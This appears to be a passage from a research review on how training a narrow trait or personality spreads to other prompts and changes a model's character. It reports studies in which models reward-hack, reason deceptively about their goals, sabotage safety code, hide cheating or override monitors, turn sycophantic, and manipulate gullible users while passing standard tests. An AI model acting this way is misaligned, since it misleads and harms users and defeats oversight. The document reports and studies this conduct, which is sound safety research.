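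So a model's default behavior partly survives an instruction to do the opposite. But one-word replies don't show that the model would carry out the requests. The result also fits any account in which both weights and prompts affect behavior. The more specific claim is that a training prompt's distance from the default predicts how far a behavior spreads to other prompts.

### Narrowness and distance from the default

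To test this claim, Zhao and colleagues needed a measure of spread. They use narrowness, which is how much more often a trained behavior appears under its training prompt than under other prompts, in percentage points:

$$\Delta(s)=B(s)-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}B(s_i).$$

Here $B(s)$ is the percentage of answers that show the behavior under the training prompt $s$, and $s_1,\dots,s_n$ are the other test prompts, excluding any that explicitly ask for it. Suppose a model mentions goblins in 60% of answers under its training prompt and in 50%, 40% and 15% under three others. The other three average 35%, so the narrowness is 25 points. It would be 60 if the model never mentioned goblins under the other prompts, and 0 if it mentioned them equally often under all four.

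Narrowness is a difference, so it can miss spillover that a ratio would show. In the earlier example, goblin mentions tripled everywhere, to 12% of Nerdy answers and 0.15% of others. The narrowness was 11.85 points out of a possible 12, which looks like almost perfect confinement. Low narrowness can also mean that the model hardly learned the behavior, so the rate under the training prompt matters too.

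The main study covered four behaviors:

- mentioning goblins;
- reasoning briefly on math problems;
- sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy;
- reward hacking, or earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend.

For sycophancy, the model learned to praise users who had correctly worked out a greatest common divisor, and was then tested on how often it confirmed wrong answers. For reward hacking, it learned to exploit stated grading criteria, and was then tested on how many of its programs passed the visible checks but failed hidden ones.

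Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B separately for each behavior under each of 15 system prompts, producing 120 models. The prompts included "You are a helpful assistant," a description of a homunculus born of alchemy, and a string of random tokens. All the training in this part was supervised, so the models imitated example answers and received no rewards.

To measure distance, the researchers gave the original model 10,000 pieces of web text under each prompt and averaged its internal activations at the last input token. They then calculated the cosine distance in the middle layers between each average and the average with no system prompt. They did this before any fine-tuning, so the distance could be used as a forecast.

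Greater distance from the default went with greater narrowness, with an average correlation across the four behaviors of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama. (The paper's abstract has this backward and links narrowness to similarity.) These correlations mean that distance accounts for about half of the variation between prompts for Qwen3-4B and about a third for Llama. Rank correlations, which give less influence to a few extreme prompts, were lower, at 0.60 and 0.47. The researchers treat distance as a way to rank prompts and say it can't predict how far a given behavior will spread.

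Distance could also measure how recognizable a prompt is, rather than how different its persona is. A strange prompt is easy to recognize, and a model might tie a behavior to any such text. Another experiment by Zhao and colleagues provides some evidence against this. They trained Llama to give risky financial advice under one of four fixed system prompts and then counted harmful answers to general questions. Narrowness was 8.2 points for a session number, 11.4 for a random code, 20.5 for a date in 2031 and 39.3 for the homunculus persona. A random code is very easy to recognize, yet the behavior mostly spread beyond it. However, the comparison includes only one persona.

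### Where the model stores the behavior

A chat model reads the system prompt, then the user's message, then a short marker that opens the assistant's turn and is the same in every conversation. Zhao and colleagues reasoned that a behavior should depend on what the network computes at this marker if it relies on the default persona, and at the system prompt if it relies on a local persona.

Activation patching tests this by running the fine-tuned model but replacing its activations, at one layer and chosen positions in the text, with those of the original model on the same input. If the behavior becomes rarer, the replaced activations were helping to produce it. For example, a model trained to hack under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant" hacked 72% of the time. Replacing the marker's activations at layer 16 reduced this to 46%.

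Across the models trained on goblins and on reward hacking, behaviors that stayed narrow depended more on activations at the system prompt, while behaviors that spread depended more on activations at the marker, as predicted. Only activations in the middle layers had much effect.

This result helps explain how one update can affect every conversation, since every conversation contains the same marker. It is weaker evidence that the marker carries a persona, because the network computes its activations there from all the earlier text, including the system prompt, so they contain much other information. The experiment also shows where a behavior is located after training, but doesn't show why training put it there.

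### How earlier training changes later spillover

Zhao and colleagues then tried to change the spread by training models in two stages. A model first learned one behavior with no system prompt, and in the second stage it learned a behavior under a persona prompt.

When both stages trained the model to mention goblins, narrowness fell from 63.5 points to 4.8. Part of that drop is unsurprising, because the first stage alone had already put goblins into 46% of answers under other prompts. But the second stage, which trained a persona, raised this to 68%. Without the first stage, the same persona training had put goblins into only 0.4% of answers under other prompts. So when the default persona already had the habit, training another persona strengthened it under other prompts too.

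The first stage also affected the results when it taught an unrelated behavior. After goblin training, sycophancy learned under a persona had a narrowness of 7.4 points, compared with 20.7 without it. The activations for the persona prompts had also moved closer to those for the default. The size of the effect varied between pairs of behaviors.

These results may help explain the difference between small experiments and ChatGPT. One of the persona prompts was the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, and the goblin habit trained under it stayed narrow, at 61.9 points. A commercial model, however, is trained at length under ordinary prompts before it learns any personality. If its training data already contain goblins, as GPT-5.5's did, a reward for one personality could strengthen a habit that the default persona already has. The two cases may also differ less than they seem, because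 a rise to 0.4% can be a large relative increase for a word as rare as "goblin".

In the first stage of a second set of experiments, Zhao and colleagues trained the model to answer 8,000 pieces of web text under the playful Nerdy sentence just as it would with no system prompt. They also tried matching the playful persona to other personas and, as a control, matching two personas unrelated to the later training prompt. None of this training taught a new behavior. The last three columns show how narrow each behavior was after the model learned it under the playful prompt.

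| First stage | Distance from default | Goblins | Sycophancy | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0221 | 61.9 | 26.0 | 18.5 |
| Playful matched to default | 0.0014 | 51.3 | 5.6 | −0.1 |
| Playful matched to amnesiac | 0.0100 | 58.9 | 14.0 | 10.3 |
| Playful matched to angel | 0.0106 | 60.4 | 11.3 | 7.4 |
| Playful matched to competitor | 0.0137 | 55.0 | 13.3 | 11.6 |
| Echo matched to amnesiac (control) | 0.0211 | 62.4 | 16.9 | 26.0 |

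Matching the playful persona to the default removed the narrowness of reward hacking and most of the narrowness of sycophancy. This is better evidence than the correlation because the experiment changed the distance directly. But in the control, where the distance barely changed, sycophancy's narrowness fell by 9 points and reward hacking's rose by 7.5. Some of the changes seen after matching may therefore come from extra training or chance.

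Goblins fit the theory least well. Their narrowness stayed above 50 points even when the distance had almost vanished, so the model could still recognize the playful prompt and attach a habit to it. The whole experiment can also be read more simply. A model that has learned to answer the same way with and without a prompt has learned to ignore the prompt, so anything it later learns under that prompt should also apply elsewhere.

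### Mild personalities and exotic ones

If the persona hierarchy model is right, a reward for a mild personality should spill over to other prompts more than a reward for an exotic one. A Friendly or Professional preset is presumably closer to the default than a Cynical one, so training Friendly would change ordinary answers more than training Cynical would. Nobody has published a comparison of spillover from rewards for different commercial presets that would test this prediction, and the distances here are guesses based on the presets' names. If the prediction holds, the presets that most affect ordinary answers would be the ones developers have less reason to check, because they sound less risky.

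*Story Imprinting* (2026) provides some independent support. It trained widely used commercial and open models on short stories about people. In one experiment, Kimi-K2.6 was trained on 8,000 stories, half about helpful characters and half about dismissive ones. In the stories, when characters were told not to do something, the helpful ones started talking about bees and the dismissive ones about crows. The researchers also swapped the animals, in case one was easier to learn. After training, the model showed the helpful characters' quirk in about 50% of ordinary chats and the dismissive characters' quirk in about 10%.

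The default persona thus picked up more of the quirks of characters who resembled it, though less similar characters still had some effect. The gap was smaller for other pairs. When the second character was a polite person asking for help, the rates were about 30% for the helper's quirk and 20% for the polite person's.

When a system prompt made the model dismissive, the dismissive characters' quirk became the more common one. The model had learned both quirks and more often used the one that matched its current persona. Training on stories differs from rewarding answers under a personality prompt, but the experiment suggests that similarity also matters outside Zhao and colleagues' setup.

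Similarity to the training prompt may also determine which other prompts a behavior appears under. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) studied prompts that bring back a behavior that training had seemed to suppress. Prompts were more likely to do so when they produced activations like those of the training prompt, while similar wording only partly predicted this. The paper looked at the distance between the training prompt and a test prompt, whereas Zhao and colleagues measured the distance between the training prompt and the default. Both distances could matter, and the first would explain why goblins increased more under Quirky and Friendly than under ChatGPT's default.

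### When a model learns the condition

Models often tie a behavior to its training prompt, even when the prompt has no connection to the behavior. In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and Warncke (2026) fine-tuned models on traits such as answering in French. They included an irrelevant sentence in every training prompt, such as a statement that Venus is the only planet that spins clockwise. When they tested the models without the sentence, some traits were weaker or had disappeared.

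This happened in five of the seven setups. A sixth was inconclusive. In the seventh, which taught a model to write in Spanish and in capital letters, irrelevant sentences made the traits spread more. Each data point came from a single training run, so the individual results are uncertain.

Researchers studying generalization can therefore miss a trait if they train under one fixed prompt and test only under another, because the model may have learned the trait only for the training prompt. Even replacing one bland system prompt with another reduced the measured effect in some of Riché and Warncke's setups. Zhao and colleagues avoid this mistake by testing each model under its own prompt as well as under others. But their results are in some tension with Riché and Warncke's, because a bland prompt should be close to the default and so should do little to confine a trait to that prompt.

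When Riché and Warncke reworded the training prompt in thousands of ways, much of the behavior that the fixed prompt had suppressed returned. This suggests a trade-off for personality features. A preset that always uses the same paragraph gives the model a fixed text to associate with a behavior. Varying the wording so that the personality works however users phrase it may also let its side effects spread more easily.

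Whether a trained behavior appears under other prompts also depends on the rest of the training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful chat. On general questions, the model gave harmful answers less than 0.4% of the time. With a system prompt to format its answer as code, the rate was 22.3%. The ordinary chats had suppressed the behavior in ordinary conversations but had not removed it.

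*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing a habit tied to one user. The researchers told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael, which produced 5,000 lists with no German words. Earlier research had shown that a model can pass on a trait to a copy of itself through such data. A copy trained on these lists alone never answered in German. But when the researchers added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the instruction, the copy answered Michael in German 72% of the time and never answered anyone else in German.

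Their explanation is that Michael's lists always combine two features, the number task and the name. With nothing to separate them, training attributes German mainly to the task, which is absent from ordinary chat. The other users' lists show the task without German, so the name has to account for it. In a simple regression model, the share of the trait that appears when Michael chats is

$$L=\frac{1}{1+c/n_p+c/(a+q\,n_c)}.$$

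Here $n_p$ is the number of Michael's examples, $n_c$ is the number of other users' examples, and $q$ measures how closely the two kinds match, from 0 to 1. The constants $a$ and $c$ measure how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the name. With the researchers' values of 50 and 1,500, Michael's 5,000 examples alone give $L=0.03$, and adding 100,000 perfectly matched examples gives 0.76. These values are only illustrative, so the closeness of 0.76 to 72% isn't evidence for the model.

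The contrasting data had to resemble Michael's. When Clarke and colleagues replaced the other users' lists with general instructions, the German disappeared. Training the playful and terse groups together provided a similar contrast. A provider that trains many personalities on the same questions may therefore get less spillover than one that trains a single personality.

### Reinforcement learning under one prompt and under many

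The contrast in these experiments came from example answers that lacked the behavior. Training the model to imitate such an answer makes goblins less likely. A reward for another personality does this only if it scores answers with goblins lower than answers without them. If goblins don't affect the score, their covariance with the reward is zero, and by Lu and Jiang's law the reward makes them neither more nor less likely. A provider could therefore train seven other personalities alongside Nerdy and still have no contrast, unless a KL penalty on their prompts preserved the old behavior.

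In Zhao and colleagues' only test with reinforcement learning, behavior trained under one prompt also appeared under others. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems under a prompt describing an expert programmer. Because of a flaw, the grader also gave full marks if the model defined its own test function that always passed. After training, the model exploited this flaw in 49.8% of its answers under the programmer prompt, 41.8% with no system prompt, 54.7% under "You are a helpful assistant", and 53.6% under a prompt that told it not to. The narrowness, which is the rate under the programmer prompt minus the average of the other three rates, was about −0.2 percentage points.

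The complete spread of cheating across prompts is less surprising than the complete spread of a personality would be. Every problem statement named the test function, so the opportunity to cheat was visible under all four prompts. The programmer prompt also asked for correct code, which a default assistant would try to write anyway.

Results from supervised training may not carry over to reinforcement learning. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) measured how strengthening one trait affects others. The effect of training trait A on trait B predicted the reverse effect fairly well with reinforcement learning (a correlation of 0.56), but much less well with supervised training (0.18). These effects are between traits, not prompts, but they show that the two kinds of training can generalize differently.

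*PerMix-RLVR* (Oh, Oh and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train Llama 3.1 8B on math problems, with a randomly chosen persona in the system prompt each time. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, regardless of the persona. The aim was to spread the skill to every persona.

Their theory uses the same formula as the playful and terse example. If the model solves a problem with probability $\mu$ under some persona before training, the best policy solves it with probability

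$$\frac{e^{1/\beta}\mu}{e^{1/\beta}\mu+1-\mu}.$$

With $\beta$ at 0.5, a success rate of 30% for one persona rises to 76%, and a success rate of 50% for another rises to 88%. The weaker persona gains more, so the ratio of worst to best accuracy, which Oh and colleagues call the persona stability score, rises from 0.60 to 0.86.

The experiment compared this method with the same training without personas. Both models then took a harder math test under 16 personas that neither had seen in training.

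| Training | Worst persona | Best persona | Stability score | Staying in character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6% | 46.0% | 0.619 | 3.19 |
| Rewards without personas | 34.0% | 49.6% | 0.675 | 3.06 |
| Rewards with varied personas | 41.0% | 48.6% | 0.818 | 3.41 |

Average accuracy was nearly the same for both kinds of training, at 46.8% and 47.1%, so the benefit went mainly to the weakest personas. The last column comes from a separate role-playing test, in which ordinary training made the model slightly worse at staying in character and training with varied personas made it better. A model can therefore learn one skill under many personas without merging them into a single character.

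But every persona had the same reward, so the method doesn't test what happens when one persona earns points for jokes and another loses points for them, or whether the model would then joke under a third persona.

Zhao and colleagues trained each model on one behavior under one prompt at a time, except in the two-stage runs, and none of the models had more than 8 billion parameters. Nobody in this line of research has trained one policy on many users' rewards at once and measured the spillover between them. Clarke and colleagues came closest by training one model to answer five differently named users in five different languages. The model learned all five habits, although they are mutually exclusive, but it learned them by imitation and could see each user's name.

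With many rewards, the shared weights would probably learn whatever the rewards have in common. Opposite tastes would largely cancel out in those weights, as they did for the playful and terse groups. But if nearly every user's reward slightly favors agreeing with the user, the gradients add up, and nothing in training ties the habit of agreeing to any one user.

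## When training on a narrow trait changes a model's character

The reward for ChatGPT's Nerdy personality favored mentions of goblins, and the habit spread outside that personality. Training can also change behaviors that no reward scored. If a reward for warmth makes a model warm toward users who asked for terse answers, that is spillover. If the same reward makes the model more willing to confirm mistaken beliefs, it has changed a different behavior, and the change also affects users who wanted warmth.

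The formula for the best policy shows one way this can happen. Suppose half of a model's answers to mistaken users are warm. The warm answers confirm the mistake 30% of the time and the others 10% of the time, so the model confirms 20% of mistakes overall. If a reward scores warm answers one point higher and $\beta$ is 0.5, the share of warm answers rises to 88% and the model confirms about 28% of mistakes. Agreement increases even though it wasn't rewarded, because the model's warm answers were already more likely to agree.

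That explanation covers only the kinds of prompts used in training. In the experiments that made researchers worry about this problem, a model trained on one kind of task also answered unrelated questions differently.

### Insecure code and the choice of a character

In February 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant answered a programming request with insecure code without mentioning the flaw. They asked the fine-tuned model eight open questions unrelated to code. It gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The researchers named this emergent misalignment, meaning broad harmful behavior that appears after training on a narrow kind of bad behavior.

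In a control experiment, the user in each training example asked for insecure code for a computer security class. A model trained on those examples did not become broadly misaligned, so flawed code alone can't explain the result. The two datasets differed in what the answers implied about their author.

Owain Evans, one of the researchers, told Qureshi (2026) that fine-tuning probably changes which character the model simulates when it writes the assistant's answers. The text that models first learn from contains few characters who sabotage Python code but are honest about everything else. Generally malicious characters are more common in that text and fit the training examples just as well.

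Bayes' rule makes the argument more precise. If $c$ is a possible character and the training data $D$ contain prompts $x_i$ with answers $y_i$, then

$$P(c\mid D)\propto P(c)\prod_i P(y_i\mid x_i,c).$$

Suppose a helpful assistant leaves an unmentioned flaw in 5% of its programs, while a generally malicious character and one that is malicious only when writing code do so every time. Ten flawed programs multiply the helpful assistant's probability, relative to either of the others, by $0.05^{10}$, or about one in ten trillion. The two malicious characters explain the programs equally well, so if the general one started out 1,000 times as probable as the narrow one, it remains so after any number of flawed programs.

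The same reasoning explains the control, since a helpful assistant would also write insecure code for a security class. It also suggests that adding ordinary helpful chats should rule out a generally malicious character but not one that is malicious only in coding contexts. Dubiński and colleagues found roughly this when they trained on a mix of insecure code and ordinary chats. But fine-tuning isn't literally Bayesian inference, and Evans says there is no full explanation yet. The most direct evidence he cites comes from OpenAI's repeat of the experiment, in which the model sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it needed to adopt a "bad boy persona".

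Fine-tuning can give a model a harmful character even when each training example is harmless. Evans's team fine-tuned a model on 90 biographical answers, such as a favorite soup and a favorite composer. Each answer could describe many people, but together they describe Adolf Hitler. The trained model gave Hitler's name as its own and expressed his political views, although the researchers had kept politics out of the data.

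A personalized reward can also consist of many harmless preferences that together suggest a certain type of person. However, Evans's team trained the model to state the preferences as its own, while a personalized reward trains it to satisfy a user who has them. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a model would take on that user's character.

*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (Su, Zhou et al., 2026) compared training on a bad character with training on bad information. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-14B on answers about health, careers and car maintenance. Some answers came from a model told to be evil, to be sycophantic or to make things up confidently. A comparison dataset contained wrong advice without any particular character. Training on evil answers produced much more misalignment than training on wrong advice, which produced almost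 none. The models trained on evil answers also kept their scores on a broad knowledge test, so a developer who measured only ability would have missed the change.

Part of this result is a trained trait spreading to new subjects, because the evil models had seen evil answers in training. If a model learns to be evil about health and is then evil about cars, no unrewarded trait has changed. The researchers also counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed clear intent to harm or control people or promoted illegal or unethical acts, so they would have missed subtler effects of wrong advice. The milder traits, sycophancy and fabrication, scored much higher than evil across all three subjects, although scores for different traits aren't strictly comparable.

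### Measuring movement toward a trait

Persona vectors, the directions in a model's activations that track traits, offer a way to look for such changes inside the model. Chen, Arditi and colleagues, who introduced the method in 2025, also used it to measure what fine-tuning had done. If $\bar h_0$ and $\bar h_1$ are the average activations on the same prompts before and after training, and $v$ is the persona vector scaled to length 1, the movement toward the trait is

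$$(\bar h_1-\bar h_0)\cdot v.$$

They fine-tuned two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on a range of datasets and measured this movement for evil, sycophancy and fabrication. The movement correlated strongly with how much of the trait the models showed after training, with coefficients between 0.76 and 0.97. Data designed to bring out one trait often strengthened others. Even math solutions containing mistakes moved models toward some of these traits, although the solutions contained nothing evil or flattering.

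A developer could take the same measurement before and after training on a personality reward, with and without the personality's prompt. But it only covers traits the developer has built a vector for. Evans also cautions that such a vector gives some control over a behavior but doesn't explain everything the model associates with a concept like evil.

### Learning to cheat during reinforcement learning

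Betley and colleagues wrote their harmful examples on purpose. A provider is more likely to cause misalignment by accident, with a reward that a model can earn by cheating. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested this accidental case with reinforcement learning. They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's production training that were vulnerable to those cheats.

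As the model learned to cheat, its behavior on unrelated tests got worse. When the researchers asked about its goals, it reasoned deceptively in about half of its answers. Evans describes cases in which it reasoned that its real goal was reward, then told the user its goal was to be helpful. When working on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Further RLHF on ordinary chat prompts made it behave well in chat, but it remained misaligned on agentic tasks.

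This experiment is closer to personality training than the insecure-code experiment, because the model learned from rewards on its own answers. But a model has usually learned that cheating on a test is wrong, and it has no comparable reason to associate playfulness with bad intentions.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report describes another experiment, which had a milder result. According to the summary in *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), the company trained an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.8 to seek reward by cheating. When a task mentioned a reward or a grader, the trained model often did whatever would raise its score, including in ways its training had not covered. If told that someone would check for cheating, it often tried to hide the cheating or override the monitor. When there was no reward or grader, it still looked well aligned and showed no sign of emergent misalignment.

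The model cheated significantly less on impossible programming tasks when the researchers described them as a test for cheating. It often reasoned that honesty was the desired behavior in such a test. The description made little difference to the model's behavior before this training. Good results on a test described this way would therefore be poor evidence of how the trained model behaves elsewhere.

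Tampering with a monitor is serious misbehavior, so the two experiments differ more in how far the misalignment spread than in whether cheating led to it. Anthropic used different starting models and the cheats also differed, so the comparison doesn't show what limited the misalignment in the second experiment.

*RL creates split personas* proposes an explanation. It argues that training on a task with a loophole has a general effect, making cheating more acceptable everywhere, and a conditional one, making it more acceptable in similar tasks. Training on other tasks cancels the general effect but leaves much of the conditional one. In the earlier model with weights $a$ and $b$, the other tasks push the shared weight $a$ back down but leave much of the change in $b$. The post contains no new experiments, but a reader who shares its view cites the Opus 4.8 result as recent evidence, noting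 that the model had learned a broad range of cheats from production training.

If this is right, a provider that trains a personality alongside a lot of ordinary data may protect users who keep the default but still leave problems for those who choose the personality. The post also suggests that misbehavior can reinforce itself. A model can't be rewarded for a flagrant violation it never commits, but rewarding slightly bad behavior may make worse behavior common enough to be rewarded too.

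### Training models to be warmer

Warmth, unlike evil or cheating, is a trait that users can select in a settings menu. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) reports the closest test of a personality that users might choose. The researchers took real conversations between people and chatbots and had each chatbot answer rewritten to show more empathy and validation while keeping the content the same as far as possible. The preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), lists 3,667 such answers from 1,617 conversations. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and four open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters on these answers.

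They then asked each original model and its warm version factual questions, with these results:

| Questions about | Increase in error rate after warmth training |
|---|---|
| Medicine | 8.6 points |
| Common falsehoods | 8.4 points |
| Conspiracy theories | 5.4 points |
| Trivia | 4.9 points |

In the Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), the original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, and warmth training raised the chance of an error by 7.43 percentage points on average. The abstract gives a higher range of 10 to 30 points. In one of the paper's examples, most models correctly answer that coughing doesn't prevent a heart attack, while a warm model might answer that it "can sometimes provide relief".

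The gap in error rate between the warm and original models widened most, to 11.9 points, when users expressed sadness along with their question. It shrank to about 5 points when users expressed admiration for the model. When users stated a false belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals', compared with 6.8 points higher on plain questions in the same analysis. So only about 4 of the 11 points come from deferring to the user's belief, and the rest reflects a general loss of accuracy.

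Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways unrelated to its style, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on cold versions of the same answers. Their error rates rose by at most 3 points and fell by as much as 13, so training on that many rewritten answers doesn't by itself reduce accuracy. Warm answers were shorter than the originals, but adjusting for length only reduced the average effect from 7.43 to 6.99 points. The researchers acknowledge that the warm and cold answers may have differed in more than warmth. For example, if the warm rewrites softened some corrections, the models would have learned directly from them to soften corrections.

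The warm models still refused harmful requests about as often as the originals, and all but the smallest kept their scores on tests of general knowledge and math. A provider that checked only refusals could therefore miss that warmth training had made the models less honest and accurate, and conclude that their core character was intact.

Ibrahim and colleagues also gave two of the original models the warmth instructions in a system prompt, without changing their weights. The rise in errors was smaller and less consistent than after training, though it reached 14 points for one model and 12 for the other when users stated false beliefs. A provider can therefore lose some accuracy just by prompting a model to be warm, though only while the prompt is in place.

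Unlike the training that OpenAI described for Nerdy, the experiment used imitation instead of a reward and taught warmth as the models' ordinary style, without a personality prompt. So the results show how warmth affects a model's other behavior, but not whether users who chose a different personality would also get less accurate answers.

### When training on good conduct spreads

Broad changes can also be improvements. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI described fifteen traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, and had a language model generate difficult conversations to test them. Each conversation came with criteria for scoring the answer. The researchers replaced 5% of a normal reinforcement learning mix with these conversations and compared the resulting model with one trained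 on the normal mix using the same amount of compute.

The trained model did better on 44 of 53 independent tests of alignment, safety and health, and significantly worse on three. Across all 53, its scores rose by 9.1 points on average. In a stricter experiment, the 5% contained only health conversations, and the model still improved on 17 of 19 tests outside health. On programming tasks that it could pass only by cheating, its score for good conduct rose from 0.14 to 0.40.

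The researchers then kept the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions. The model didn't improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, whereas rewarding beneficial traits had improved seven of them. The behavior being rewarded therefore matters more than the subject of the conversations. A developer whose personality reward scores only tone can't expect these benefits, even when training on questions that call for honesty.

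Training on good traits also made the model harder to corrupt. System prompt instructions to engage in bad medical conduct lowered the ordinary model's average score on health tests from 0.395 to 0.144, but lowered the trait-trained model's score only from 0.455 to 0.336. Instructions to give careful medical advice improved both models' scores by similar amounts, so the trait-trained model still followed helpful personas.

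The researchers also fine-tuned models to give bad medical advice. A model that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning lost 0.36 points on a general misalignment test scored from 0 to 1, while the trait-trained model lost 0.08. But as Jagadeesh and colleagues note, ordinary reinforcement learning might have given similar protection. The 0.36-point loss also conflicts with Su and colleagues' finding that wrong advice has little effect. The models and tests were different, so neither result supports a general rule.

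These findings fit the idea that training selects a character, but the evidence for one overall "good character" is limited. Across OpenAI's models from o3 to GPT-5.5, the average rank correlation between scores on different alignment tests was 0.107. One common factor explained 28% of the variation, compared with the 15% to 21% expected by chance. Most of the variation was therefore specific to individual kinds of behavior, and a personality could improve one kind while harming another.

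Evans expects the effects of training on a narrow good trait to spread much as those of training on a narrow bad trait do, but he doesn't think this makes the two equally useful. Developers want a very specific kind of good behavior almost every time, and nearly any departure from it counts as misalignment.

### Which personality rewards carry the most risk

Rewarding a personality style seems most likely to change another behavior when the two already occur together, either in human writing or in the model's own answers. Warmth often accompanies reassurance and agreement, so rewarding it is riskier for honesty than rewarding a taste for goblins. The results for cold training suggest that a terse preset such as Efficient carries less of this risk. The Friendly preset may be risky for a second reason if Zhao and colleagues are right that personalities close to the default spread most.

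An ordinary personality reward is less likely to make a model broadly malicious. The security-class control suggests that this happens only when the model learns behavior that implies bad intentions, which jokes and kind words don't. The danger grows if the model can earn the reward by deceiving people or cheating the scorer, because it then practices conduct that it associates with a bad character. A reward based on users' satisfaction can make this possible even if its designers only wanted to adjust the model's tone.

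Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens studied such a reward in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026). They trained eleven models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on simulated users in three settings. Half the users rated answers highly when they served a short-sighted wish, such as approval for taking up smoking to stay thin. The other half's ratings more closely matched what was good for them. The prompts contained clues to which kind of user was asking. A model could also please the first group safely, for instance through its tone.

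Larger models tended to be safer in one setting and more harmful in the others. The rank correlation between a model's size and how much more harmfully it treated the first group was −0.84 when the model acted as a life coach, +0.81 when it gave general advice, and +0.72 on political questions. In further tests, the reversal depended on details such as the role assigned to the model and whether the prompt stated the user's weakness or left the model to infer it. Most safety benchmarks run before training did not predict the outcome.

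The effect of earlier safety training also depended on the algorithm. In this experiment, the models learned only from answers they had written themselves, so a model that never produced a harmful answer couldn't be rewarded for one. Training on answers from elsewhere removes that protection, so a provider could lose it by using one personality's answers as examples for another.

Of these experiments, only Eshuijs and colleagues trained one policy on rewards that differed between users, and they used only two types of user rather than many individual tastes. Their main measure subtracts the harm done to the second group from the harm done to the first. It would be zero whether the model treated everyone well or equally badly, so it can't detect a change in character that affects all users equally.

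## Learning to please whoever gives the reward

When rewards are personalized, a policy can earn more by telling users apart. Training strengthens anything that helps it do so, such as picking up clues from a user's wording, profile or stored notes. The policy that earns the most reward infers what the current user rewards and produces it.

The reward usually measures approval, so the model learns to give each user answers they approve of. When a user likes short answers, this is what personalization is for. But people sometimes approve of answers that harm them. Someone who wants to stop taking their medication may give a thumbs-up to a chatbot that encourages them to stop. Training reinforces that encouragement just as it reinforces short answers for a user who likes them.

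Suppose 98% of users rate an honest answer one point above a flattering one, and the other 2% rate the flattering answer one point higher. The reference model gives each answer half the time and $\beta$ is 0.5, as in the playful and terse example. If the policy can't distinguish the two groups, the honest answer's average reward is 0.96 points higher, and everyone gets flattery about 13% of the time. If it can distinguish them, the 2% get flattery 88% of the time and everyone else gets it 12% of the time.

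Across all users, flattery rises only from 12.8% to 13.4%. A developer who tracks the overall rate would see almost no change, while the most easily flattered users would get flattery in nearly nine out of ten answers. Making this group smaller wouldn't protect its members, because the best policy for each user doesn't depend on how common users like them are.

### An experiment with simulated users

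Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training produces this behavior. Companies have good reasons to train on their users' ratings, which cost nothing to collect and show what individual people like. The researchers used Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small open model that had already gone through safety training, and had other language models play the users. They built four settings:

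| Setting | What the simulated users rated highly | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful wish, such as using drugs | To encourage the wish and leave out the consequences |
| Travel and other bookings | A conversation with no mention that the booking tool had failed | To claim that the booking had succeeded, or to discourage it |
| Advice about a risky choice | The conversation after they made the choice and enjoyed it | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users made the choice |
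| Political questions | Agreement with their views | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The researchers used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which trains a model on individual answers marked good or bad, so it can use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings directly. In each round, the current model talked to the simulated users. The researchers then trained it on the conversations with especially high or low ratings, using them as good and bad examples, to produce the model for the next round. They continued until the ratings stopped rising.

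In the first experiments, harmful answers could get approval from every simulated user. The original model mostly behaved well, and the method could find harmful strategies only in what the model happened to write. Harmful behavior still appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

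A model that learned to exploit users on one subject also did so on other subjects in the same setting, and often in other settings.

### When only 2% of users are easy to manipulate

Most people would not reward a therapy chatbot for encouraging drug use, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with two kinds of user. A small group rewarded harmful encouragement, while the rest preferred good advice. Each conversation began with a description of the user. The descriptions suggested that people in the small group were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, and that the others made their own decisions.

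Even when only 2% of users were gullible, the model learned to encourage their harmful wishes while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The effect showed little sign of fading when the share was even smaller. It also appeared when the descriptions didn't reveal that these users were gullible, so the model could use other differences to tell the groups apart.

This behavior is hard to detect. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language gave the model trained with 2% vulnerable users the same scores as the original model. Checking real conversations would work better but could still miss the harm. If the model harmed 80% of the vulnerable users, a random sample of 100 conversations would have a 20% chance of containing no harmful answer.

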